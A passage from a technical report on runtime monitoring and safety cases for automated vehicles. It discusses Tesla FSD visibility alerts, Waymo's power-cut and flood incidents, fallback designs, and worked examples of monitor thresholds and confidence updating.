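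The brakes have to come on well before the 5 seconds are over. The car can stop in time if

v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ d,

where v is the speed, t is the total delay before braking, a is the deceleration and d is the visibility. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², braking from 30 m/s takes 75 metres. That leaves 75 metres, or 2.5 seconds, for everything that comes before it. With invented times for each step, a handover and an automatic stop compare as follows:

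| Step | Handover to the driver | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | 1 s, 30 m | 1 s, 30 m |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 s, 15 m | 0.5 s, 15 m |
| Alert the driver, who looks up and brakes | 2.5 s, 75 m | – |
| Brake to a stop | 75 m | 75 m |
| Distance needed | 195 m | 120 m |

The automatic system stops the car 30 metres short of the obstacle. With a handover, the alert reaches the driver 3.5 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle without braking, but the driver starts to brake only 30 metres away and hits it at about 84 km/h.

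A visibility monitor has an advantage here because it can trigger when the fog begins, before there is any obstacle. Slowing down then gives every later response more time. If the car slows to 89 km/h, the same handover fits within 150 metres. If visibility falls to 50 metres, the car has to slow to 37 km/h.

A remote operator can't help with an emergency on this timescale. In its letter to Markey, the driverless taxi company Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Most of the wait is for a person to read the request and respond, and the average total is "a matter of seconds". Waymo says that the software on the car handles collision avoidance and that remote assistance is not meant for it.

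### Tesla's visibility alerts

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. A driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. Its degradation detection system is a runtime monitor that is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating an allegation that this monitor is defective because it fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

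NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. If the allegation is right, the monitor failed in the same conditions as the system it was meant to protect, so detection and alerting used up the time the driver needed.

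Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to NHTSA, Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which suggests it would have made no difference to the other six. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras.

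The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in the company's data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Without a reliable count of failures, nobody can calculate what share of dangerous conditions the monitor detects.

In July 2026 the regulator asked Tesla for a time budget in all but name. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it requests four intervals for each kind and severity of reduced visibility in which FSD hands control to the driver:

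- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from that recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage;
- from the first detection until any alert to the driver;
- from the alert until the system disengages.

Tesla also has to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise at all. In those conditions the first interval never ends, so improving the alert would not help.

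Other questions concern how quickly a driver would respond. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency asks what studies supported the change. Drivers probably take longer to notice a silent yellow message, which would lengthen their step in the budget even if the monitor worked as quickly as before. NHTSA also asks Tesla to comment on public statements such as Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A footnote on Tesla's website says that FSD requires active supervision, but a driver who believed Musk's statement would have little reason to prepare for a handover in fog.

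NHTSA also asks for the monitor's thresholds and its counts of true and false detections. For every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, Tesla must report whether detection of real problems got worse. Tesla's answers, which were due by 12 August 2026, could show whether the company accepted more missed shifts in exchange for fewer false triggers. NHTSA does not conclude in the July letter that the system is defective.

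### A fallback that does not share the fault

A fallback is useless if it relies on the assumption that has just failed. If glare blinds a camera, a second program that analyses the same images is a poor backup. A human driver is a better backup but only partly independent, because the driver looks into the same low sun or fog. The driver may also have relaxed because the system seemed to be working well. NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to intervene.

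Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, describe a design with several levels of fallback for a car's perception system:

1. Several different AI models each produce a list of the objects around the car. A monitor compares the lists, and a voting mechanism excludes any model that deviates too far from the others.
2. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car changes to a conventional program that involves no machine learning.
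3. If neither path is good enough, the car carries out an emergency stop or a similar manoeuvre, or alerts a control centre where a person can change its driving mode, stop it or drive it remotely.

The second level is necessary because voting works only if most of the models are right. Models trained on similar data can miss the same object. If two out of three overlook an overturned lorry, the vote excludes the one that detected it. The conventional program can still find the lorry because it doesn't depend on training examples. It groups nearby points from the car's laser sensor into clusters and checks their size and shape with fixed rules, treating box-like clusters as vehicles and cylindrical ones as pedestrians.

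The program is independent of the training data but still depends on the laser sensor, so heavy spray could affect both paths. Its fixed rules are also crude. For example, a person lying in the road doesn't resemble an upright cylinder. Aslam and colleagues have tested both monitors on real vehicles. A safety case that used this design would also have to show how well the car drives on the fallback path alone, since the car depends on that path in the scenes that are hardest for it.

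Remote assistance can also fail from the same cause that makes cars need it. For example, a power cut may disable both traffic lights and the mobile-phone masts that connect cars to remote staff. Engineers also cannot assume that a car will reject bad advice. All the companies that Senator Markey questioned said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions from remote staff, but his office says that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

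### Remote assistance in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they generally did. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could proceed and waited for the answer.

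Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The cars begin to detect dark signals, without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depot because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to exceed the usual volume markedly, and answers slow down |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the removal of cars |

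Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for reasons other than dark signals, such as congestion, so it doesn't measure how much traffic the cars blocked at those signals.

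The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) focuses on the consequences. It reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that at least three cars hindered emergency services, and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is evidently the number of stops, many of them by the same cars.

This can happen even to a system that normally works well. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote agents, each request takes an agent one minute, and the cars normally send 10 requests a minute. The agents can answer 20 a minute, so they are busy half the time and cars rarely wait. If the cars sent their requests independently, 30 or more would arrive in the same minute only about once in eight years.

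A power cut affects all the cars at once. If the request rate rises to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After ten minutes, about 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. Even if the rate returns to normal, the agents need another ten minutes to clear the queue. During that time, the waiting cars can block other cars, which also ask for help. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking one another in images from San Francisco. He adds that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, because staff may need to free one particular car before the rest can move.

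One cannot predict such a queue from average demand. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken a minute of an agent's time, 11 agents could have handled them over the 11 hours. Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty for its whole fleet of 3,000 vehicles, though that figure is from February 2026 and the agents also serve other cities. The requests overwhelmed the staff because so many arrived at once in the evening.

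The company's other channel for help was also overloaded. The city's emergency managers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo took "full responsibility" for the gaps in communication. It said it had not suspended service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The power company's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic.

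The cars had recognised the dark signals, so the failure was in their response. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fairly describes the staffing and the late suspension, but the software contributed by making cars wait in junctions for an answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that a car looks for a safe place to pull over if it can't maintain a stable connection. A time limit on waiting for an answer would also cover cases where the connection works but nobody is free to respond.

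Waymo has made two changes that address the queue directly. One is an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. For the tripling in the example, the formula from the section on thresholds gives a detection delay of about a minute, even with an average run length of nearly two years. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension, so a prompt alert would be valuable if somebody had the authority to act on it.

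The second change reduces demand by letting Waymo mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send requests about dark signals, as a company manager explained in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). In the example, this could remove most of the extra requests without new staff. It also removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution, so the safety case now relies more on the cars' own decisions at dark junctions.

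That judgement may be harder than it sounds, because during the power cut police officers directed traffic at some junctions, where the rules of a four-way stop don't apply. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls in November 2026, one over incidents in which people were directing traffic by hand.

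### Flood water in San Antonio

In San Antonio, Texas, a Waymo car detected the danger and still drove into it. On 20 April 2026, the empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the company says that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The flood washed it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The events ran as follows:

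- Early April: high water catches another Waymo car in the city, as Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports.
- 20 April: the flood sweeps the second car away. On the same day, Waymo restricts where and when its cars may drive if there is a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.
- 24 April: Waymo's Safety Board reviews the problem and decides on a recall.
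- 6 May: this is the submission date on the recall report, although NHTSA's reply dates the report to 1 May.
- 11 May: NHTSA acknowledges the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and asks for an amended report, because the final remedy is still under development.

The recall covers 3,791 automated driving systems, all owned by Waymo. The report describes the defect as a rule of behaviour under which a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. The failure was therefore in the car's decision, and a more sensitive water detector would not have helped because the car had already detected the water.

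The report gives no reason for the rule. Perhaps its designers wanted to avoid rear-end collisions, a real danger for a car that stops on a fast road. But slowing down helps only if the danger is lower at lower speeds. Slowing down makes a collision less severe, but deep water can carry away a slow car as easily as a fast one. The response relied on the road being passable, which the detector's alarm had just given reason to doubt.

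Waymo's interim remedy uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars out of conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. In effect, the company narrowed the ODD and moved the trigger from the car to the fleet. This gives much more time to respond, since a forecast can come hours before the flooding. The remedy also reduces availability, and it fails if the forecast misses a storm or the map omits a low stretch of road. More than a week after the flood, the service was still shut down across San Antonio.

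Stopping in front of a flood causes problems too. During a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, a Waymo car stopped before water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Several Waymo cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets that day (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*), and the company then suspended its Bay Area service (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). A blocked lane is a much better outcome than a car in a creek, but it can hold up an ambulance.

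### What to do when the monitor does not know

In San Francisco, the Waymo system was uncertain whether the car could cross a junction, so the car waited. In San Antonio, the system responded to similar uncertainty about crossing the water by driving on slowly. Each response would have suited the other situation better, so neither "stop when uncertain" nor "proceed with care when uncertain" is safe as a general rule.

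A monitor should at least report uncertainty as a separate result. If it can only output "safe" or "unsafe", its designers have to assign every unclear case to one of the two in advance, and whoever receives the result can't tell that the case was unclear. The monitor should output "unknown" when data is missing or old, when sensors disagree, or when an input is outside the range on which engineers tested the monitor. The system should never treat "unknown" as "safe", because then a dirty lens would switch off the protection without anyone noticing.

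The right response to "unknown" depends on how bad each mistake would be, as in the calculation in the section on thresholds. It also depends on how long the uncertainty lasts, because a pause that is harmless for five seconds may block a junction if it lasts five minutes. Engineers can therefore specify a sequence of responses. A car at a dark traffic signal could ask for help and wait ten seconds. If no answer came, it could take its turn when its sensors showed a clear junction, or otherwise pull over to the kerb, out of the flow of traffic. A car facing water of unknown depth would stop while still on dry road, then turn or reverse to a safer place, and the sequence would not allow it to drive into the water at any stage.

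A specification that only forbids dangerous behaviour doesn't lead engineers to such sequences, because a car that never moves satisfies it. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes two limits for automated systems in general:

L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max.

L_system is the set of behaviours the system can produce, L_max contains everything it is permitted to do, and L_min contains what it must be able to do. For a robotaxi, L_max would exclude driving into deep water, and L_min would include clearing a junction without remote help. Gopinath notes that L_min only requires a behaviour to be possible. A guarantee that the car will clear the junction within ten seconds is a separate requirement, which depends on conditions such as a free exit.

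### Repairing the input or checking safety directly

Many monitors respond to a distribution shift by making the model abstain, meaning the system ignores its output. Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, object that many shifts don't cause failures, so the model often abstains needlessly, and that abstention leaves the system without a decision if no person is available to help. They propose monitoring safety instead of the shift, and repairing the input so the model can keep working.

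One monitor predicts whether a vehicle is about to break a safety rule. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about how quantities change over time. The monitor predicts the vehicle's path and calculates a robustness value, which measures how far that path is from breaking the rule. For example, if the rule is to stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle for the next three seconds, and the closest predicted distance is 3.5 metres, the robustness is 1.5 metres.

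The prediction may be wrong, so the monitor puts an interval around the predicted robustness value, here 1.5 metres. If the interval extends 1 metre either way, its lower end is 0.5 and the monitor raises no alarm. If it extends 2 metres, its lower end is −0.5 and the monitor raises one. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the interval after the true value falls outside it and narrows it after the true value falls inside. Its guarantee holds under any shift, whereas older methods assumed that the data had not shifted or had shifted only by a limited amount.

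In simulations with fixed and moving obstacles, the monitor detected most violations in good time, even after a shift. Letting the path predictor continue to learn during operation reduced false alarms. Lin and Lee say the method must use less computation before it can run in real time. The guarantee also has a limit that matters for a safety case, because adaptive conformal prediction controls how often the intervals are wrong only over a long period. Errors can cluster just after a sudden change, when the car most needs a correct answer. The monitor also relies on the perception system to locate obstacles. If that system misses a pedestrian, the predicted path may look safe.

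The second example, SuperStAR, repairs images before they reach a classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining. A program trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, chooses a sequence of corrections, such as removing noise or spreading out the brightness values to increase contrast. The corrections are meant to bring the new images closer to a reference set, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. On images with changed weather and other corruptions, the repairs restored part of the lost performance.

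The earlier example of a hazy speed-limit sign shows why full recovery is often impossible. A program given the strength and colour of the haze could multiply the reduced contrast of 40 by five to restore it to 200, but it would also multiply the camera's random noise by five. If the haze is at full strength, or the sun has saturated the pixels, there is no contrast left to restore.

Repair also makes some monitors less informative. SuperStAR moves an image towards the reference data, so an OOD detector could score the repaired image as normal even if the correction had removed a faint pedestrian along with the noise. Engineers who use such a method should keep a monitor on the original image, limit the strength of the corrections the car may rely on at high speed, and measure the classifier's errors on repaired images with known labels.

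## Writing the justification and using it when a trigger fires

A fallback protects people for the next few seconds or hours. Somebody then has to decide whether the safety case still holds, and that person may never have met the engineers who built the monitor. The monitoring strategy justification exists for this reader. Picardi and colleagues want it to explain why each monitor exists, but they give no template. To act on a trigger, an assessor would need at least the following for each monitor:

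- the claim that it protects and the challenge that it watches for;
- the signal and how often it updates;
- the trigger and the calculation or judgement behind it;
- the expected false-trigger rate and detection delay;
- the response and its deadline;
- the person responsible;
- the ways in which the monitor itself can fail.

The assessor can use the expected false-trigger rate to judge how seriously to take a trigger. If a monitor is expected to fire falsely once in five years and it fires in its second month, chance is a poor explanation. A named person matters because the information is often scattered. For road vehicles, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy list fleet owners, independent garages, manufacturers and private owners as possible sources, perhaps in several countries. They want one organisation to be responsible for collating the information.

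### A specimen for a speed-sign reader

The sample below builds on Picardi and colleagues' example of a car that reads a 30 mph sign on a British motorway. All the sample's figures are invented. The fleet has 100 cars that together drive 2,000 motorway miles a day.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim protected | On motorways, the reader reports at most 4 false speed limits per 1,000 miles. A false low limit could make a car brake in fast traffic. |
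| Challenge | False readings have become more common since the tests. |
| Signal | Readings of 20 or 30 mph while GPS and the map place the car on a motorway |
| Update rate | On the car, at every reading; across the fleet, every night |
| Baseline | In 200,000 test miles, 0.5 such readings per 1,000 miles, out of 2 false readings of all values |
| Trigger | A cumulative sum reaches 8.2. Each reading adds 0.69, every 1,000 miles subtracts 0.5, and the sum never falls below zero. |
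| Derivation | The sum is designed to detect a doubling, which would bring all false readings to the limit of 4. The threshold is ln 3,650, for an average run length of at least 3,650 blocks of 1,000 miles. |
| False triggers | At most one in five years on average |
| Detection delay | About three weeks after a doubling, five days after a fourfold rise |
| Response | The car ignores each such reading at once. After a fleet trigger, all cars take motorway limits from the map by the next morning, and impact assessment starts within one working day. |
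| Responsible | A named safety engineer and a named deputy |
| Monitor's own failures | Wrong GPS position, outdated map, missing nightly reports, or a reader that has stopped reporting signs and so produces a reassuringly low count |
| Accepted gaps | Missed signs, and all roads other than motorways; other monitors cover these |

The baseline is only an estimate. At this rate, 200,000 miles produce about 100 readings, and a count of that size varies by about 10 per cent by chance. If the true rate were 0.55 instead of 0.5, the run length would still be about seven years by a standard approximation, so the entry on false triggers would still hold.

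The false readings made during the delay must be accepted in the safety case. After a fourfold rise, the cars would make about 74 of them before the trigger fires, twice as many as the claim allows over the same distance.

### The argument behind the specimen

The table records the engineers' decisions, but they also need an argument that those decisions protect the claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote argument templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory. Their template for a monitored sensor has claims about the sensor, the "guards" that watch it and the recovery action. A side claim must justify why these parts together give the system the required property. They describe the structure as ordinary, and the difficult reasoning goes into the side claim.

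They distinguish guards on the environment, on the model's internal health and on its behaviour. The motorway check is a behaviour guard, because it compares the reader's output with a rule about plausible outputs. Applied to the specimen, the template gives this argument:

- **Top claim:** the operator stops relying on the sign reader on motorways before an increase in false readings creates an unacceptable risk.
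- **Sensor:** at release, the reader made 2 false readings per 1,000 miles. *Evidence:* labelled recordings from 200,000 test miles.
- **Guard (weakest step):** the count of 20s and 30s rises when false readings of all values become more common. *Evidence:* labelled recordings with glare, dirt and unfamiliar signs.
- **Recovery:** every car changes to map limits by the morning after a trigger. *Evidence:* practice runs on the fleet and an audit of the map.
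- **Side claim:** the parts work in combination, because the camera and the GPS have no common fault and the delay is short enough. *Evidence:* fault-injection tests and the delay calculation.

The guard claim is the weakest because only a quarter of the false readings in the tests were 20s or 30s. The monitor counts only these, on the assumption that they are representative of the rest, but a new kind of roadside advertisement could produce false 50s without any extra 20s or 30s. The car already ignores 20s and 30s, so the monitor does not count the readings that can still make it brake. Staff could detect these errors by labelling a random sample of all motorway readings every month, at a recurring cost.

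Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to collect defeaters for monitor arguments, and several apply here. The guard and the sensor may fail from the same cause, the guard may be too slow, and a guard that intervenes too readily may make the wider system unsafe. In their example, Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards and the recovery action, because the argument requires more confidence in these parts than in the sensor. The specimen does the same. A learned monitor such as Vardal and colleagues' haze detector would need its own evidence on data, training and tests.

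### Arguing that the set is sufficient

Even if every monitor has a good entry, the monitors together may not be enough. Ratiu and colleagues describe what an argument for a whole set of safety performance indicators (SPIs) would have to establish. The set must catch losses and near misses after they happen, predict losses early enough for the organisation to react, and cover all the important parts of the safety case. The argument also needs claims that the company collects SPI violations dependably, analyses them in time and responds effectively.

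Ratiu and colleagues doubt that any set of SPIs can be sufficient in an open world, so a justification shouldn't claim that its list of challenges is complete. It can make a narrower claim that a reviewer can check: that named people examined every element of the safety case and also used hazard analyses and incident records, and that each challenge they found has either a monitor or an accepted gap.

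A decision to leave a risk unmonitored needs as much explanation as a monitor. For the sign reader, an entry might read: "We do not monitor for stolen or vandalized signs because the car also has speed limits from its map. The head of safety has accepted this gap until the March review." The entry names the protection that makes the gap tolerable, so the team that maintains the map can see that the safety case depends on the map.

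The set also needs evidence from operation that the whole arrangement works. Three of Ratiu and colleagues' meta-SPIs suit this purpose. One fires when staff can't find a conclusive cause for a violation, another when the same SPI is violated again after a response, and the third when violations continue despite a restriction on operation. In the last case, Ratiu and colleagues call for immediate, tighter restrictions, up to grounding the fleet.

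### What happens after a trigger

Picardi and colleagues do not expect anyone to automate impact assessment, because the assessor has to understand why the monitor exists and how the safety case works, and then judge how far the effects extend. A rule can detect that the sum has reached 8.2, but a person has to work out whether the cause also affects the pedestrian detector, which uses the same camera.

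Suppose that the specimen's trigger fires three weeks after a doubling. By then the fleet has recorded about 40 suspicious readings, few enough for a person to look at every image. The assessor first goes through the monitor's own failure modes, then sorts the images by car, place and software version. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy advise checking at least every branch of the safety case that refers to the trigger, and asking whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only one region. The images could lead to any of these outcomes:

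| What the assessor finds | Outcome | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the readings come from one car with a cracked lens, since replaced | Documented rebuttal | The assessor records why the claim still holds for the fleet |
| The signs are genuine and stand on a new road beside the motorway | False trigger | Engineers correct the map and restart the sum |
| Low winter sun causes the readings on a few stretches of road | Restricted operation | Cars use map limits there, and the safety case states the restriction |
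| A haulage firm has put round "30" stickers on its lorries | Retraining | The model, its evidence and its monitors all need work |

A rebuttal answers the counter-evidence and leaves the system as it is. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy accept, for example, that a shortfall in one pedestrian detector may be tolerable while other means of detection compensate for it. But such a rebuttal uses up a safety margin. If the camera team excuses its shortfall by citing the lidar, and the lidar team later excuses its own by citing the camera, each document looks reasonable but the car has lost both protections. Adding the rebuttal to the safety argument, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest, at least lets the lidar team see that the camera team already relies on the lidar. The team should also give the rebuttal its own monitor.

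Restricted operation covers measures such as lowering the speed or excluding an area. After the San Antonio incident, for example, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads with a flood risk. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want the interim safety case to state such limits at its top level so that nobody can overlook them. Whatever the outcome, Picardi and colleagues' change impact report records how the assessor reached it.

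### Retraining without starting again

After retraining, the safety case describes a model that no longer exists. Picardi and colleagues describe the usual answer as a complete new assessment, which is slow and expensive. They take their alternative from transfer learning, in which engineers keep large parts of a trained network fixed and retrain only some layers. In the same way, a safety team would keep the parts of the argument that the change does not touch. For the lorry stickers, the work might divide like this:

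| Part of the safety case | After retraining |
|---|---|
| The limit of 4 false readings | Stays as it is |
| Evidence about the old images and their labels | The team reuses it |
| New images of lorries | The team has to justify how it collected and labelled them |
| Test results | The team runs all the old tests again and adds tests with stickers |
| Monitors and their justification | The team derives them again |

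The saving comes mainly from the second row. Picardi and colleagues suggest that "frozen" portions of the model may need no new assurance work either, but that is harder to defend because the retrained layers can use the frozen layers' output in new ways. They concede that even a small change in the data can have unpredictable effects, and that they have no strategy yet for partly re-assuring models that learn incrementally. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* takes the stricter view that evidence from one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. Running the old tests in full satisfies both positions and takes little work once the images have labels.

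The monitors have to be rebuilt because their baselines come from the old model. Suppose retraining cuts the suspicious readings from 0.5 to 0.2 per 1,000 miles, and the engineers leave the trigger unchanged. If the rate later triples to 0.6, each 1,000 miles adds about 0.42 to the sum on average and subtracts 0.5. The sum tends to fall, so the monitor does not fire even though the reader is doing three times worse than in its new tests. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly warn that when a network learns a confidence score during training, any change to the model requires a new threshold, which may be impractical for some applications.

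### New data, new labels or a narrower scope

Retraining was one of several ways to handle the lorry stickers. Picardi and colleagues describe three options when a model performs poorly on some subclass of inputs: gather new data, label the subclass separately in the existing data, or narrow the safety case to exclude the subclass. In 2023 they wrote that no guidance existed on how to choose.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes tagging each claim in advance with the estimated cost of renewing its evidence. A claim is reopened when monitoring data contradict it or confidence in it drops below a set level. After a change, an analysis sorts the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers repair them in an order that reflects cost and importance to safety. This would help a team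 plan its work, but the paper does not address whether more data would repair a claim better than a narrower scope. Abeywickrama and colleagues have implemented only the design-time phase, for an illustrative nuclear inspection robot.

*CUBICS* (August 2026) comes closer to a rule. It estimates a model's performance in each kind of driving situation, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. If performance is poor and the uncertainty is low, the model has a systematic weakness and needs improvement. If performance looks adequate but the uncertainty is high, the developers need to run more tests in that situation before deploying there, or they can restrict the ODD while they collect the data. The rule still does not weigh the cost of each option, and it does not cover relabelling. Zheng and colleagues' research agenda (October 2026) still lists certification over a system's whole life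 as an open challenge.

### Updating confidence with numbers

CUBICS rests on subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that include ignorance. An opinion about a claim has three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r observations in favour of the claim and s against it, they are

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

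With no observations, uncertainty is 1. The constant 2 is conventional for yes-or-no claims, and a larger constant would make uncertainty shrink more slowly.

Herd and colleagues use this to update a safety case while the vehicle drives. Their monitor for the construction-cone detector examines ten frames at a time and records a violation for each frame in which the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. Frames without a violation count in favour of the claim, while violations count against it and also bring a penalty that moves belief directly to disbelief. The penalty is proportional to the disbelief that the ten frames have produced.

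A small example starts from 36 successes and 2 failures. If four of the next ten frames are violations, those frames on their own give a disbelief of 4/12, or one third. The last row assumes that the penalty moves exactly that share of the belief:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After ten frames without a violation | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
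| After ten frames with four violations, by counting alone | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| The same frames, with the penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The penalty matters most when the safety case starts from a large test. The cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. Without the penalty, four violations in ten frames would lower this only to 0.954, too small a change to notice.

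In Herd and colleagues' simulated drives, belief and uncertainty changed as intended. Belief dropped when the detector missed partly hidden cones and then recovered slowly, and more uncertainty remained after a short night-time drive than after the longer ones. However, nobody compared the resulting beliefs with how often such claims turn out to be true, so the drives do not show that the beliefs are accurate.

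Under the counting rule, a detector that missed 40 per cent of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so belief in a claim based on 96 per cent detection would keep rising. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would increase confidence in the cone detector. A real safety case would need a stricter threshold and would have to exclude frames without cones.

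CUBICS addresses a different problem, the way an average hides weak spots. It divides the ODD into situations such as "rain, night" and keeps an opinion for each. If the car is unsure which situation it is in, it divides the evidence: with an 80 per cent chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. The researchers first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 rounds the estimates had converged on the true values. They then tested a current object detector on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of road scenes. For people, the results included these:

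| Conditions | People in the images | People found | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled figure would reassure an engineer who had to approve driving in fog, but the last row would not. The paper treats fog at dawn or dusk as a case of insufficient data, which calls for a restriction or more tests. The data already support the stronger conclusion that the detector finds fewer than half of the people in such fog. If it found half, and the 22 cases were independent, it would find five or fewer less than 1 per cent of the time. The cases may not be independent, since several people can appear in one image, but a cautious operator would restrict driving in these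 conditions first and collect more images afterwards.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

A figure such as "belief 0.956" can look more precise than the evidence justifies. The uncertainty in these methods depends only on the number of observations, not on whether the test images resemble the road, the labels are correct or the claim is the right one. Herd and colleagues add uncertainty by hand for doubts about their dataset, so part of the result is expert judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" very much a research topic. In many situations they expect a qualitative approach, in which engineers deal with each defeater until they judge it no longer a significant source of doubt.

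CUBICS replies that people already use numbers, and that a single detection rate is worse because it gives "false precision", while showing the uncertainty for each situation gives engineers something they can act on. For detecting people, recombining the situations into one overall estimate gave 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. From a single observation, a truck missed on a foggy night, the method gives a detection rate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, whereas a plain percentage would be zero.

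This is a good reply on sample size, but it does not answer the objection about relevance, which is more serious for a monitor of distribution shift. CUBICS gives old and new observations equal weight and assumes a fixed failure rate within each situation, a limitation that the paper acknowledges. If detection on clear days fell from 65 to 50 per cent, the estimate after another 1,000 people would still be 62 per cent, with less uncertainty than before. Subjective logic is therefore more useful for comparing situations and deciding where to test than for detecting change. Detecting change requires a cumulative sum or a similar monitor, whose trigger should prompt the team to discount the old data.

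### What standards and regulators require

UL 4600 covers vehicles that operate without human supervision. The third and latest edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), added autonomous trucks and, according to UL, a more precise definition of one preferred form of SPI.

The monitoring clauses that Ratiu and colleagues list require developers to include SPIs in the safety case, collect violations and use the data to improve the product. When developers update the software, their impact analysis has to consider whether the SPIs need to change too. They must also link SPI data to the version of the item that produced them, which would keep them from judging a retrained sign reader by its predecessor's baseline.

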